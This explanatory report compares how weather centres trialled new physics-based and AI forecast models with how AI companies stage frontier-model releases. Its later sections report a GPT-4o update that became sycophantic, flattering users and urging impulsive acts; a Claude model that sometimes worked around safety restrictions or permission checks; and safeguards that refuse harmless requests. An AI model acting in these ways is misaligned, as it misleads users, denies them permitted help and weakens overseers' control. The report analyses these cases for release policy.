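The year of early data was useful mainly to people with the skills to process it. McPheeters (2026), who makes the weather program LuckGrib, reported in *RRFS now pre-production* that the data had changed in several ways when the model moved from early access to the official test feed. The Storm Prediction Center had built a REFS version of its popular HREF viewer but kept it internal to NOAA until launch, so forecasters outside NOAA who preferred a website could not use it. A determined user could have compared the models through the winter of 2025–26, but many of those asking for more time would have found it difficult.

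Some people regretted the NAM's departure, but one contributor to the Stormtrack forum thread *NAM Proposed Termination* called it a good thing overall, complaining that the model did poorly after about 36 hours, could not handle tropical cyclones and forecast too much rain over mountains. In the service's own comparison, the RRFS forecast precipitation better than the NAM on average.

### The weakness in cold-air damming

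The average doesn't show that the NAM was probably better in at least one situation, cold-air damming. This happens when a shallow layer of cold air becomes trapped against the eastern side of the Appalachian Mountains. Rain falling into it can freeze on roads, trees and power lines, so a model that removes the cold air too early may forecast ordinary rain when an ice storm is coming.

The service acknowledged that the NAM was known for handling these events well and that the RRFS was probably worse at them. That judgement rested on forecasters' impressions, because nobody had carried out a comprehensive assessment. The service made the problem a priority for later versions, but switched off the NAM in November, just before the season in which damming does the most harm. The official evaluation, the main period for outside judgement, had run only from April to June and so missed the winter,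 as had happened with GFS version 15.

When a user asked about derechos, the service's verification database did not separate these windstorms from other events, so the service asked colleagues at the Storm Prediction Center. They examined three derechos from June 2026 and found the new models about as useful as the HRRR and HREF. Three storms are too few to prove much, but the check took less time than a season of parallel running and addressed the user's concern.

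### Products that disappeared with the NAM

Some users depended on the NAM without ever looking at it. For decades, pilots and dispatchers had planned flights with coded text tables of winds and temperatures at different altitudes. The tables for the mainland United States, Alaska and Hawaii took their data from the NAM. AIN's *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3* (2026) reported that these tables were retired on the same day as the model.

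The Aviation Weather Center directed users to its Graphical Forecasts for Aviation, which it describes as more detailed and more frequently updated. Those forecasts may well be better, but people and software that read the coded table cannot use them as a direct substitute. The retirement notice in May covered the NAM's output at length but did not mention the aviation tables. A centre can list every file its own model produces and still miss a product that another office makes from one of them.

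The service also ended two other kinds of text forecast from the NAM. One statistically corrected the model's output for particular places, and the other was a compact bulletin that one user called "a poor man's sounding", meaning a rough profile of the air above a station. The service recommended the National Blend of Models for corrected forecasts. Another user objected that the Blend does not show which model its numbers come from, so it is less helpful to a forecaster who wants to compare sources. A scorecard would not show any of these losses, because it measures the quality of forecasts and these users had lost the format in which they received them.

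### Did the trials decide anything?

On one reading, both trials worked. The service delayed its flagship global model for months because of evidence from the parallel run, some of it from people outside the service. It also kept the HRRR, the regional model that had clearly outperformed the RRFS when forecasters used them. The systems it retired had gone five to eleven years without a major upgrade, and their replacement was about as good or better on most measures.

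The less favourable reading is that NOAA had already committed itself and the trials could change only the details. It had selected FV3 for its next generation of models before the evaluation of GFS version 15, so rejecting the model would have disrupted a much larger programme. NOAA did not state in either the pause notice or the launch notice how large a cold bias would have prevented the launch. The RRFS then went into service with the same core even though NOAA was already working on its replacement. The fix for the RRFS's best-known weakness, excessively strong storms, had to wait for a later version. The only RRFS delay with a known reason gave users time to adapt their software. The developers used delays that had happened anyway to improve the forecasts.

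The first reading fits the GFS case better. A centre that cared only about its investment could have launched in February and promised a correction later. For the RRFS, the trials seem to have influenced which models it replaced, while computing and maintenance costs had more influence on when the older models ended. Cost is not necessarily a bad reason to retire a model, because staff who maintain one from 2017 cannot spend the same hours improving its successor, and the public does not benefit from four overlapping systems that nobody has time to fix.

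Limited computing power is a weaker excuse for not having assessed cold-air damming. NCEP's 2018 procedure allowed evaluators to ask for reruns of particular past storms. Rerunning a dozen well-known Appalachian ice storms would have used far less computing power than keeping the NAM for another winter, and would have shown forecasters in the region before November how far to trust the new model.

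## Were AI weather models held to the same tests?

When ECMWF and NOAA introduced AI models in 2025, they kept their physics-based models running, so forecasters could ignore a poor AI forecast. The RRFS, by contrast, replaced older models on the day it launched. Both centres had run early versions of their AI models on live weather data for well over a year, longer than most physics upgrades get. But ECMWF launched with a rainfall fault that the earlier runs could not have revealed. NOAA launched with a known weakness in forecasting hurricane intensity, apparently gave users about two weeks' notice at most, and took six months to set up a public page of routine scores.

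### Sixteen months in public at ECMWF

ECMWF began running AIFS in real time in October 2023, four times a day, and let anyone download the forecasts. In February 2024 it refined the grid from about one degree to a quarter of a degree. In *AIFS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) compared the finer version with the physics-based IFS on the weather of 2022, which they had not used for training. AIFS's errors were about 10% smaller through most of the lower atmosphere. It also placed tropical cyclones much more accurately, largely because its storms moved at a more realistic speed. But it made the cyclones too weak, and outside the tropics its rain forecasts for the first few days were worse than the IFS's.

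The version that went live on 25 February 2025 was newer than the one in the trial. It added variables, including soil moisture, cloud cover and wind at turbine height, and limits that ruled out impossible results. The limits were necessary because the trial version had forecast negative rainfall and, in some places, more rain from showers than rain in total (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*).

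The new version also introduced a fault that put spots of rain where there should have been none. ECMWF's *AIFS Single 1.1* attributes them to a mistake in how much weight the training gave to soil moisture. Because soil moisture was one of the added variables, 16 months of running the earlier versions could not have exposed the mistake. ECMWF corrected it on 27 August, six months after the launch. NOAA had a similar problem with version 15 of the GFS. Late repairs introduced faults that most of its long trial could not have exposed.

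The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July 2025, after a release-candidate phase. During that phase, the forecasting company WeatherBELL directed its customers to ECMWF's list of known faults (*ECMWF AIFS Ensemble v1 Release and More*). In its launch announcement, ECMWF (2025) called the physics-based ensemble "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with other parts of the Earth system.

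### What a 20% gain means

ECMWF announced gains of "up to 20%" for both AI models. *What you need to be aware of when using ECMWF's ML models* (Plumridge and Haiden, 2025), a briefing for working forecasters, examines what such a figure means. It uses a skill score where 0 means no better than quoting the usual climate for the date and 1 means a perfect forecast. From July to October 2025, the AI ensemble scored about 15% higher than the physics-based one for both temperature and rain. These gains were 5% of the full 0-to-1 scale for temperature and 3% for rain.

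These two sets of figures give the approximate scores. If 0.05 is 15% of the old temperature score, that score was 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33.

| Forecast | Relative gain | Gain on the 0–1 scale | Implied score, physics-based | Implied score, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground | 15% | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Rain over 24 hours | 15% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

These gains are worthwhile in a field where centres spend months confirming an improvement of half a percent, but most of the forecast error remains.

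The single-forecast model's successive forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern for a given day also jumped about 15% less than those of the IFS. In the medium range, its rain forecasts stayed useful for half a day to a day longer. Its temperature forecasts showed a large improvement over flat land, but in mountains, running the physics-based model on a finer 4.4 km grid brought a more consistent benefit.

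ECMWF publishes scorecards comparing the AI and physics-based models, along with lists of the AI models' faults. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* begins with forecasts that are too smooth, so software that detects weather fronts by looking for sharp changes in temperature finds fewer of them the further ahead the forecast goes. *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* describes unrealistic patterns beneath high mountains such as the Andes, mainly in forecasts more than ten days ahead. It also reports that the ensemble's spread is too wide on average, which makes the weather look less certain than it is.

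### NOAA's three models

NOAA launched three AI systems on 17 December 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) makes a single forecast. AIGEFS is a 31-member ensemble, and HGEFS combines those members with the 31 members of GEFS, NOAA's physics-based ensemble. NOAA built the AI models by further training Google DeepMind's GraphCast on NOAA's analyses.

The scientific testing was substantial. Tabas, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, ran two forerunners of AIGFS twice a day through 2023, making 730 forecasts with each, on weather that was not in their training data. The developers had given one extra training on a mixture of NOAA and ECMWF analyses. For the other, they had repeated more of the training, using NOAA's analyses alone. Both models were often worse than the GFS in the first two days but beat it on many measures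 after that, with errors in the pressure pattern about 10% smaller at day ten.

The result for temperature near the ground depended on which analysis the developers scored the forecasts against. Against NOAA's analysis, the mixed-data version was worse than the GFS for the first four or five days, but against ECMWF's it was better after the first day. It had apparently kept some characteristics of the ECMWF data on which Google DeepMind first trained GraphCast.

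Both forerunners forecast Atlantic hurricane tracks better than the GFS did, but intensity worse, at every range. The mixed-data version had the larger overall improvement but also the larger intensity errors. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, AIGFS 1.0 followed the mixed-data approach, so NOAA seems to have chosen the version that was better overall but worse at forecasting hurricane intensity.

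The mixed-data version had been running in real time since 28 April 2024, and a public demonstration began in May 2025. But according to *NOAA's Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*, by Frolov, Wang and colleagues, the demonstration's single forecast came from the version trained only on NOAA analyses. That version was apparently closely related to AIGFS, though the demonstration's ensemble used the mixed-data method.

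| | ECMWF's AIFS Single | NOAA's AIGFS |
|---|---|---|
| First real-time runs of an early version | October 2023 | 28 April 2024 |
| Launch | 25 February 2025 | 17 December 2025 |
| Time between them | 16 months | Nearly 20 months |
| Main fault at launch | Spots of false rain | Hurricane winds too weak |
| Version meant to correct it | 1.1, 27 August 2025 | 1.1, 27 July 2026 |

NOAA was open about the weakness. In October, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that hurricane intensity forecasts were worse in both AIGFS and HGEFS, and promised a fuller review of the scores within weeks. The launch announcement repeated the warning for AIGFS, but its description of AIGEFS was less clear. In the text republished by WeatherNation, one passage describes AIGEFS as having 18 to 24 hours more skill than GEFS, and another describes the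 two as comparable.

NOAA's *Change Log* is probably wrong to credit AIGFS 1.0 with a training method that overcomes the double penalty. According to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), that method replaced the ordinary squared error in version 1.1.

### How much notice did users get?

If the National Weather Service numbers its notices in order, it announced the AIGFS launch no more than 15 days ahead. LuckGrib's *AI GFS*, a page by the maker of a sailing weather program, lists NOAA's launch notice as number 25-89, and notice 25-82, the National Weather Service's *Termination of NCEP Model Data Service FTPPRD* (2025), is dated 2 December. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Domestic Aviation Forecast System (DAFS) v1.0* (2025) gave 30 days' notice of a new set of aviation products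 due the same week as AIGFS, and users had 36 days' notice of GFS version 15.1.

The service issues requests for comments separately, so the number does not rule out an earlier one. A short notice also does less harm when a model is new. The usual 30 days protect people whose software reads files about to change, and no software depended on AIGFS yet.

That excuse is weaker for version 1.1. The service announced the upgrade at 19:20 UTC on 27 July 2026, and it took effect with that day's 12 UTC run. On a day in August, LuckGrib had downloaded the 12 UTC forecast by 16:32. If the July timetable was similar, users received the new model's first forecast nearly three hours before the announcement.

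The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) to Version 12.3.20* (2026) also announced a change to a physics-based ensemble on the day it took effect, but that change was a bug fix. AIGFS 1.1, by contrast, was a retrained model that predicted stronger hurricanes and different rainfall. Forecasters who had learned to add a few knots to the winds in AIGFS hurricanes might now add too much.

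Routine public scores also came late. The National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced pages of scores for all three systems on 17 June 2026, exactly six months after the launch. In their poster on the AIGFS scores, *Development of Operational Verification Capability*, Shi, Bentley and colleagues argue that standard scoring is critical to building trust because AI models make different kinds of errors. That is a good reason to have the pages ready before launch. The scores were favourable when they appeared. AIGFS 1.0 was significantly better than the GFS at forecasting the pressure pattern and had a smaller temperature bias over the mainland United States.

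### The case for launching quickly

Waiting also has a downside. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that the GFS had the worst Atlantic track forecasts of any public model in the 2025 hurricane season, according to a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami. NOAA already had evidence from the previous year that its AI forerunners forecast tracks better, but it didn't release the official version until after the season ended. The demonstration partly made up for the delay, although outsiders had less reason to rely on an experimental product.

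Because the physics-based models keep running, an AI model does not have to be better at everything. NCEP's 2007 criteria allowed no substantial degradation in any operational field, so AIGFS could have been refused as a replacement for the GFS because the hurricanes it forecasts are too weak. Alongside the GFS, it can be useful for hurricane tracks alone, provided forecasters know to take intensity from another source. This is harder with HGEFS, which mixes AI and physics-based members in one product and whose intensity forecasts were worse than those of the physics-based ensemble it includes.

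The low computing needs of AI models are a weaker argument for a short trial, because they also make testing faster. AIGFS finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, and AIGEFS uses 9% of the computing resources of GEFS. Tabas and colleagues' model needed two minutes on one graphics processor for a ten-day forecast, so all 730 forecasts for 2023 would take that processor about a day. The developers of GFS version 15 needed exclusive use of a supercomputer to test three years of forecasts. Testing of an AI model is limited instead by the amount of weather that was not in its training data.

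### Training uses up the test years

A physics-based model can be tested on almost any past year with good observations, although developers may have tuned it to some of those years. An AI model may do well on a year from its training data partly because it has memorised what happened. Developers therefore keep some years out of training for testing. They also want to train on the most recent weather, which best matches today's analyses, so the boundary between training and test years moves each time they retrain.

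| Model | Training data up to | Published test on |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental AIFS, 2024 | 2020 | 2022 |
| AIFS Single 1.1 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Forerunners of AIGFS | 2022 | 2023 |
| AIFS ENS version 2 | 2024 | January–March 2026 |

The 2022 test was fair for the experimental AIFS but would not be fair for version 1.1. The AIFS ENS version 2 scorecards that ECMWF links from *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* cover 90 days in one northern winter. Short tests are risky here because Lang and colleagues found that AIFS and GraphCast were close over the year, but each led the other for several weeks at a time.

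NOAA may soon have the same difficulty. On its Project EAGLE website, NOAA compares AIGFS with the GFS and other models on 1,460 forecasts for 2025. Version 1.1 of AIGFS was trained on four years of NOAA analyses, and the archive that Tabas and colleagues used begins in March 2021. If the training data starts then, it runs into 2025, so part of that year would no longer be a fair test of the new version.

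AI models also complicate the bit-for-bit check that ECMWF uses for a new IFS cycle. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. ECMWF warns users that they cannot exactly reproduce an official AIFS forecast on their own machines. Anyone checking a copy therefore has to decide how large a difference is harmless.

### Why AI forecasts are smooth

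Developers trained the first AIFS and AIGFS to minimise squared error, which favours blurred forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring 100 km/h winds to town A or town B, while the other town gets 20 km/h. Forecasting 60 km/h for both towns gives a lower expected squared error than forecasting 100 km/h for town A and 20 km/h for town B.

| Forecast | Squared error if the storm hits A | If it hits B | Average |
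|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h at A, 20 km/h at B | 0 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 60 km/h at both | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The second forecast halves the average error, but it describes weather that cannot happen and warns neither town of a severe storm.

The double penalty applies here too, and the way AI models are trained complicates it further. A physics-based model's equations are separate from the squared error used to score its forecasts, but developers trained these AI models on much the same score that appears on the scorecard, so a good result is partly evidence that the training worked. Plumridge and Haiden advise forecasters to look also at how much detail a forecast contains. In the IFS, wind energy starts to fall away at scales of around 100 km, compared with about 1,000 km in AIFS Single on the first day and 2,000 km by the tenth.

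Better training can reduce the problem. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes a version of GraphCast retrained with a score that treats the strength and position of weather features separately at each size. In forecasts from the summer of 2022, ordinary GraphCast made tropical cyclones progressively weaker over time. The retrained model kept them about as strong as in the ECMWF analyses used as its reference, where cyclones are slightly too weak. NOAA adopted a score of this general kind for AIGFS 1.1.

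AIFS ENS avoids much of the blurring because ECMWF trained it to produce a realistic range of forecasts instead of one best compromise, but it still makes cyclones too weak. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) reports that AIFS ENS underestimated their winds by 23–30 knots (about 43–56 km/h) beyond the first 12 hours, and links this to the model's coarser grid. The study also tested using the AI ensemble only to steer the large-scale flow in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The combination kept realistic winds and gained 12 to 24 hours in track accuracy between days three and six. For hurricanes, this looks like a better use of the AI model than running it separately, though it gives up most of the computing savings.

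### When another system's upgrade changes the forecast

An AI model can also get worse when its code has not changed. This happened to ECMWF's AIFS in tests with the new IFS analysis before the joint upgrade of May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that temperature errors near the ground rose by up to 20%. That is as large as the biggest gain ECMWF had advertised for AIFS, but both figures are maximums and may not describe the same forecasts.

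The new-cycle data that ECMWF used for retraining included only one month of northern winter, which Clare and colleagues think probably explains the remaining errors in Arctic temperatures.

A trial of an AI weather model is therefore valid only for the analysis used in the trial. NOAA's AI models have the same dependence, since AIGFS starts from the GFS analysis and AIGEFS from the starting conditions of GEFS. If NOAA upgrades the GFS without testing AIGFS on the new analysis, official AIGFS forecasts could get worse even though AIGFS itself had not changed.

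With the May upgrade, ECMWF also stopped running Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which it had kept for comparison with AIFS. Forecasters now have fewer independent AI models on ECMWF's charts to check AIFS against.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Smoothing affects storms of a kind the model has seen many times. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version of NVIDIA's FourCastNet on the weather of 1979 to 2015 and another on the same years with every cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. They then tested both on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

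The two versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary global weather, so a normal scorecard would have shown almost no difference between them. But the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Other versions, trained without strong cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific, kept some skill in the ocean where the examples were missing. An AI model may therefore forecast a region's first Category 5 storm better than a storm stronger than any on record anywhere.

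This is good evidence because the researchers changed only the training data. But it covers one fairly early model, and removing three whole categories leaves a wider gap than a real record usually has.

Zhang and colleagues used real record-breaking weather instead. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, FuXi, with ECMWF's physics-based model on heat, cold and wind more extreme than anything comparable in the training data. The AI models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. This suggests that the models have difficulty forecasting beyond their training data, since ordinary forecast errors would not obviously grow in this way.

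More recently, probabilistic AI models missed far fewer heat records than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, so not all AI models share the weakness. But a heat record often exceeds the old one by a degree or so, and the model has trained on many similar hot days elsewhere. The result therefore does not show how the same models would handle an unprecedented hurricane. A centre could find out before launch by repeating Sun and colleagues' experiment on its own model. It would need to train a second copy, which takes about three days for AIFS Single.

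### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

The AI model that did best on hurricanes in 2025 came from Google DeepMind, not from either centre. In June of that year, the company began sharing the experimental cyclone model with the National Hurricane Center. Forecasters there could look at it beside their usual guidance, but they still wrote the official forecasts. The arrangement resembled Stream 1.5, in which the same forecasters saw selected models before the models became operational.

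In McNoldy's preliminary comparison, DeepMind's model forecast Atlantic storm tracks most accurately. Its average error five days ahead was less than half that of the GFS. But the GFS was unusually inaccurate that year, and the comparison left out ECMWF's model because its forecasts were not yet publicly available. The season also had only 13 named storms, a small sample for judging any model.

*TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, compared several models in the North Atlantic, including AIFS, the physics-based GEFS and specialised hurricane models. Among the models that gave probabilities, a version of DeepMind's had the lowest average error for both track and intensity. One likely reason is that DeepMind trained it on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as on analyses, in which storms tend to be too weak. If so, AIFS and AIGFS make hurricanes too weak because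 of how their developers trained them, and other AI models need not have the same problem.

The benchmark also measured how often the storm's centre fell inside a circle drawn for each forecast, which should happen 70% of the time. DeepMind's model was much more accurate than GEFS, but its circles contained the centre less than 70% of the time, a fault that an average error would not show. An emergency manager who used the circle to choose which counties to prepare would leave some out too often, even with the better forecast.

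## How do AI companies stage the release of frontier models?

AI companies also introduce their most capable models in stages. Employees use a new model first, then selected outsiders, sometimes a small share of ordinary users, and finally the public. The practice goes back to OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and misleading news articles. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

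OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep the weights of their most capable models private and give customers access over the internet, so they can change or withdraw a model after release. But their release decisions still depend mainly on whether people could use the model to do serious harm, whereas a weather centre mostly wants to know whether a new model forecasts better than the old one.

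### Who gets the model, and when

Companies describe much of this process in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers internal use, outside testing and general release. The comparison on live traffic comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update it had to withdraw.

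| Stage | What the company measures | Who can stop the release | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Whether the model breaks rules while working for employees | At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A summary in the system card |
| Selected partners and testers | Dangerous abilities, and how well the safeguards work | The same two people, with advice from testers | Testers see the model, and the public sees a summary |
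| Small share of live traffic | Users' ratings, choices between two answers, and usage | OpenAI, which names no individual | Users see answers but not the overall results |
| General release | Misuse, complaints and other feedback | The company, by withdrawing the model | The model and its system card |

Anthropic monitors the model during internal use. It found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety restrictions or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Internal use resembles a test bed because people try the model on real work. But work at an AI company may have little in common with work in a hospital pharmacy or a power grid's control room.

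Outsiders may not know that this stage has begun. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. ECMWF, by contrast, gives customers test data for months before an upgrade.

Access for selected partners doesn't always lead to general release. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic limited the previous version, Mythos 5, to a small number of partners, starting with Project Glasswing members. By September it was admitting vetted life scientists and planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards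 for approved users soon. *Behold Mythos!*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, calls the split reasonable while security teams continue their work. It also reports that some observers think Anthropic emphasises danger to persuade customers that its technology is the most powerful.

For the live comparison, OpenAI runs an A/B test. It gives the candidate model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users who have the incumbent. Unlike in a weather centre's parallel run, people act on the candidate's answers during the test. A user who gets bad medical advice, for example, may follow it.

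### Release criteria in a safety framework

A safety framework sets capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would require a model to have stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy has four, and the table shows how the company applied them to Mythos 5.1.

| Threshold | Anthropic's planned safeguards | Judgement on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Programs that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding weaknesses, and protection against theft | May have crossed it, so the safeguards apply |
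| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | Not crossed |
| Sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily | Monitoring, and published reports on the system's abilities, behaviour and risks | Relevant, with the risk of catastrophe rated low |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Much stronger security, full records of critical AI development, and outside review | Not crossed |

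A model that crosses a threshold can still go on sale if Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, judge the safeguards adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the release if the case for it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

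Anthropic's original policy was closer to a go/no-go rule. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it is developing a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

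The argument does little to help a water company decide whether the model is safe to use at a pumping station, though it may be right about the total risk to the world. A rival AI company's carelessness would not make the model more reliable at that station. Weather centres rarely face this competitive pressure, since a centre that delays an upgrade can keep using its current system and still has the same public duty.

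### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1

Anthropic used both automatic tests and human judgement to assess Mythos 5.1 against the weapons thresholds. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that included images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. A third test required the model to design DNA fragments that could get past suppliers' checks for dangerous orders. It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubted that this test was a good guide to success in a real laboratory. The company concluded that the model might have crossed the lower weapons threshold.

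The higher threshold required more judgement. In one exercise, five teams of biologists and experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the others, and the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

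This suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise. But five teams are a small sample, and the threshold concerns world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic decided that the model did not meet the threshold because it had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only experts were likely to catch. The company acknowledged some uncertainty and applied the wider biology safeguards it had used for Mythos 5.

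Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) would cause a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and went ahead with the release.

Anthropic bases its final assessment on the production release candidate and on trends in earlier versions. The human testers in the weapons exercises generally used an earlier version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing that version is a sensible way to measure danger, because it shows roughly what someone might achieve after defeating the safeguards. It is less useful for judging reliability, which depends on how the version customers receive behaves, including what it refuses.

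### Reliability in a particular service

None of the four thresholds concerns whether the model is accurate enough for a hospital or fast enough for an emergency call centre. Anthropic acknowledges that its policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to separate rules and research. The system card includes scores for healthcare questions, but these measure capability and are not conditions for release.

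When answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. A student might prefer Mythos 5.1, while a hospital might prefer Mythos 5 because it declines more often. As with severe-storm forecasts, the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a company that sells one model to everyone cannot make the right choice for every customer.

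Safeguards can also make a model less useful to public services. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests because the company wants a wider safety margin in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 does this less often than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The model could refuse legitimate requests from a water company's security staff during an attack, and a release test aimed at misuse might count that refusal as a success.

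### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how a release can go wrong even when test results look good. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. To build each one, developers often tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one candidate.

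The April candidate changed how the model used memory, newer data and feedback from users. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this candidate, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy here meant telling users what they wanted to hear, including flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

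ECMWF groups its changes and tests them together to catch this kind of interaction. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but its release tests did not measure sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but none of that work was yet part of the release process.

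The standard tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each candidate model at length, which it informally called "vibe checks". Some of these testers disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than these vague warnings and launched the update.

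The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and other signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

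A larger A/B test might not have helped. Suppose that 70% of users who describe a reckless plan approve of the old model's cautious reply, while 85% approve of the new model's encouragement. With these invented figures, the new model would score higher in the conversations where its advice was worse, and a larger sample would make OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model and to judge the A/B test. AI weather models have a similar problem when developers train them to minimise the same error that appears on the scorecard.

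### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Previously, it had mostly used tests for false statements and deception to track progress, while the tests that could stop a release had mainly concerned malicious users. It also committed to blocking launches because of qualitative warnings, even when A/B test results are good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers.

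This promise brought OpenAI closer to the weather centres' practice. NCEP's 2007 criteria had made the opinions of forecasters at six national centres a formal part of the decision. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object or who weighs their objections against the scores, so the promise may be hard to keep when a warning is as vague as it was in April 2025.

Human testers can also be wrong. At the 2024 Spring Forecasting Experiment, participants marked down an ensemble because the organisers had shown them incorrect probabilities. A sensible response to a vague warning is to hold the release long enough to find out what is bothering the testers and then design a test for it. OpenAI could have drawn on its research into emotional reliance to do this.

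OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected users to notice little difference. It now says it will tell users about even subtle changes and explain known limitations. It did not promise a minimum notice period, whereas NCEP's users get at least 30 days' notice before a model's output changes.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. It also gave outside evaluators different versions of the model, including some without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The findings of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. Evaluators contribute findings to the launch decision but cannot veto it.

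Anthropic publishes its wider risk reports every three to six months, so they do not have to come before a particular release. Outside reviewers get each report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment publicly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have made their decision by then, though Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board sees the report.

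A full outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important details. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed that threshold. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review, and the trust must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their success must not depend entirely on work from AI companies.

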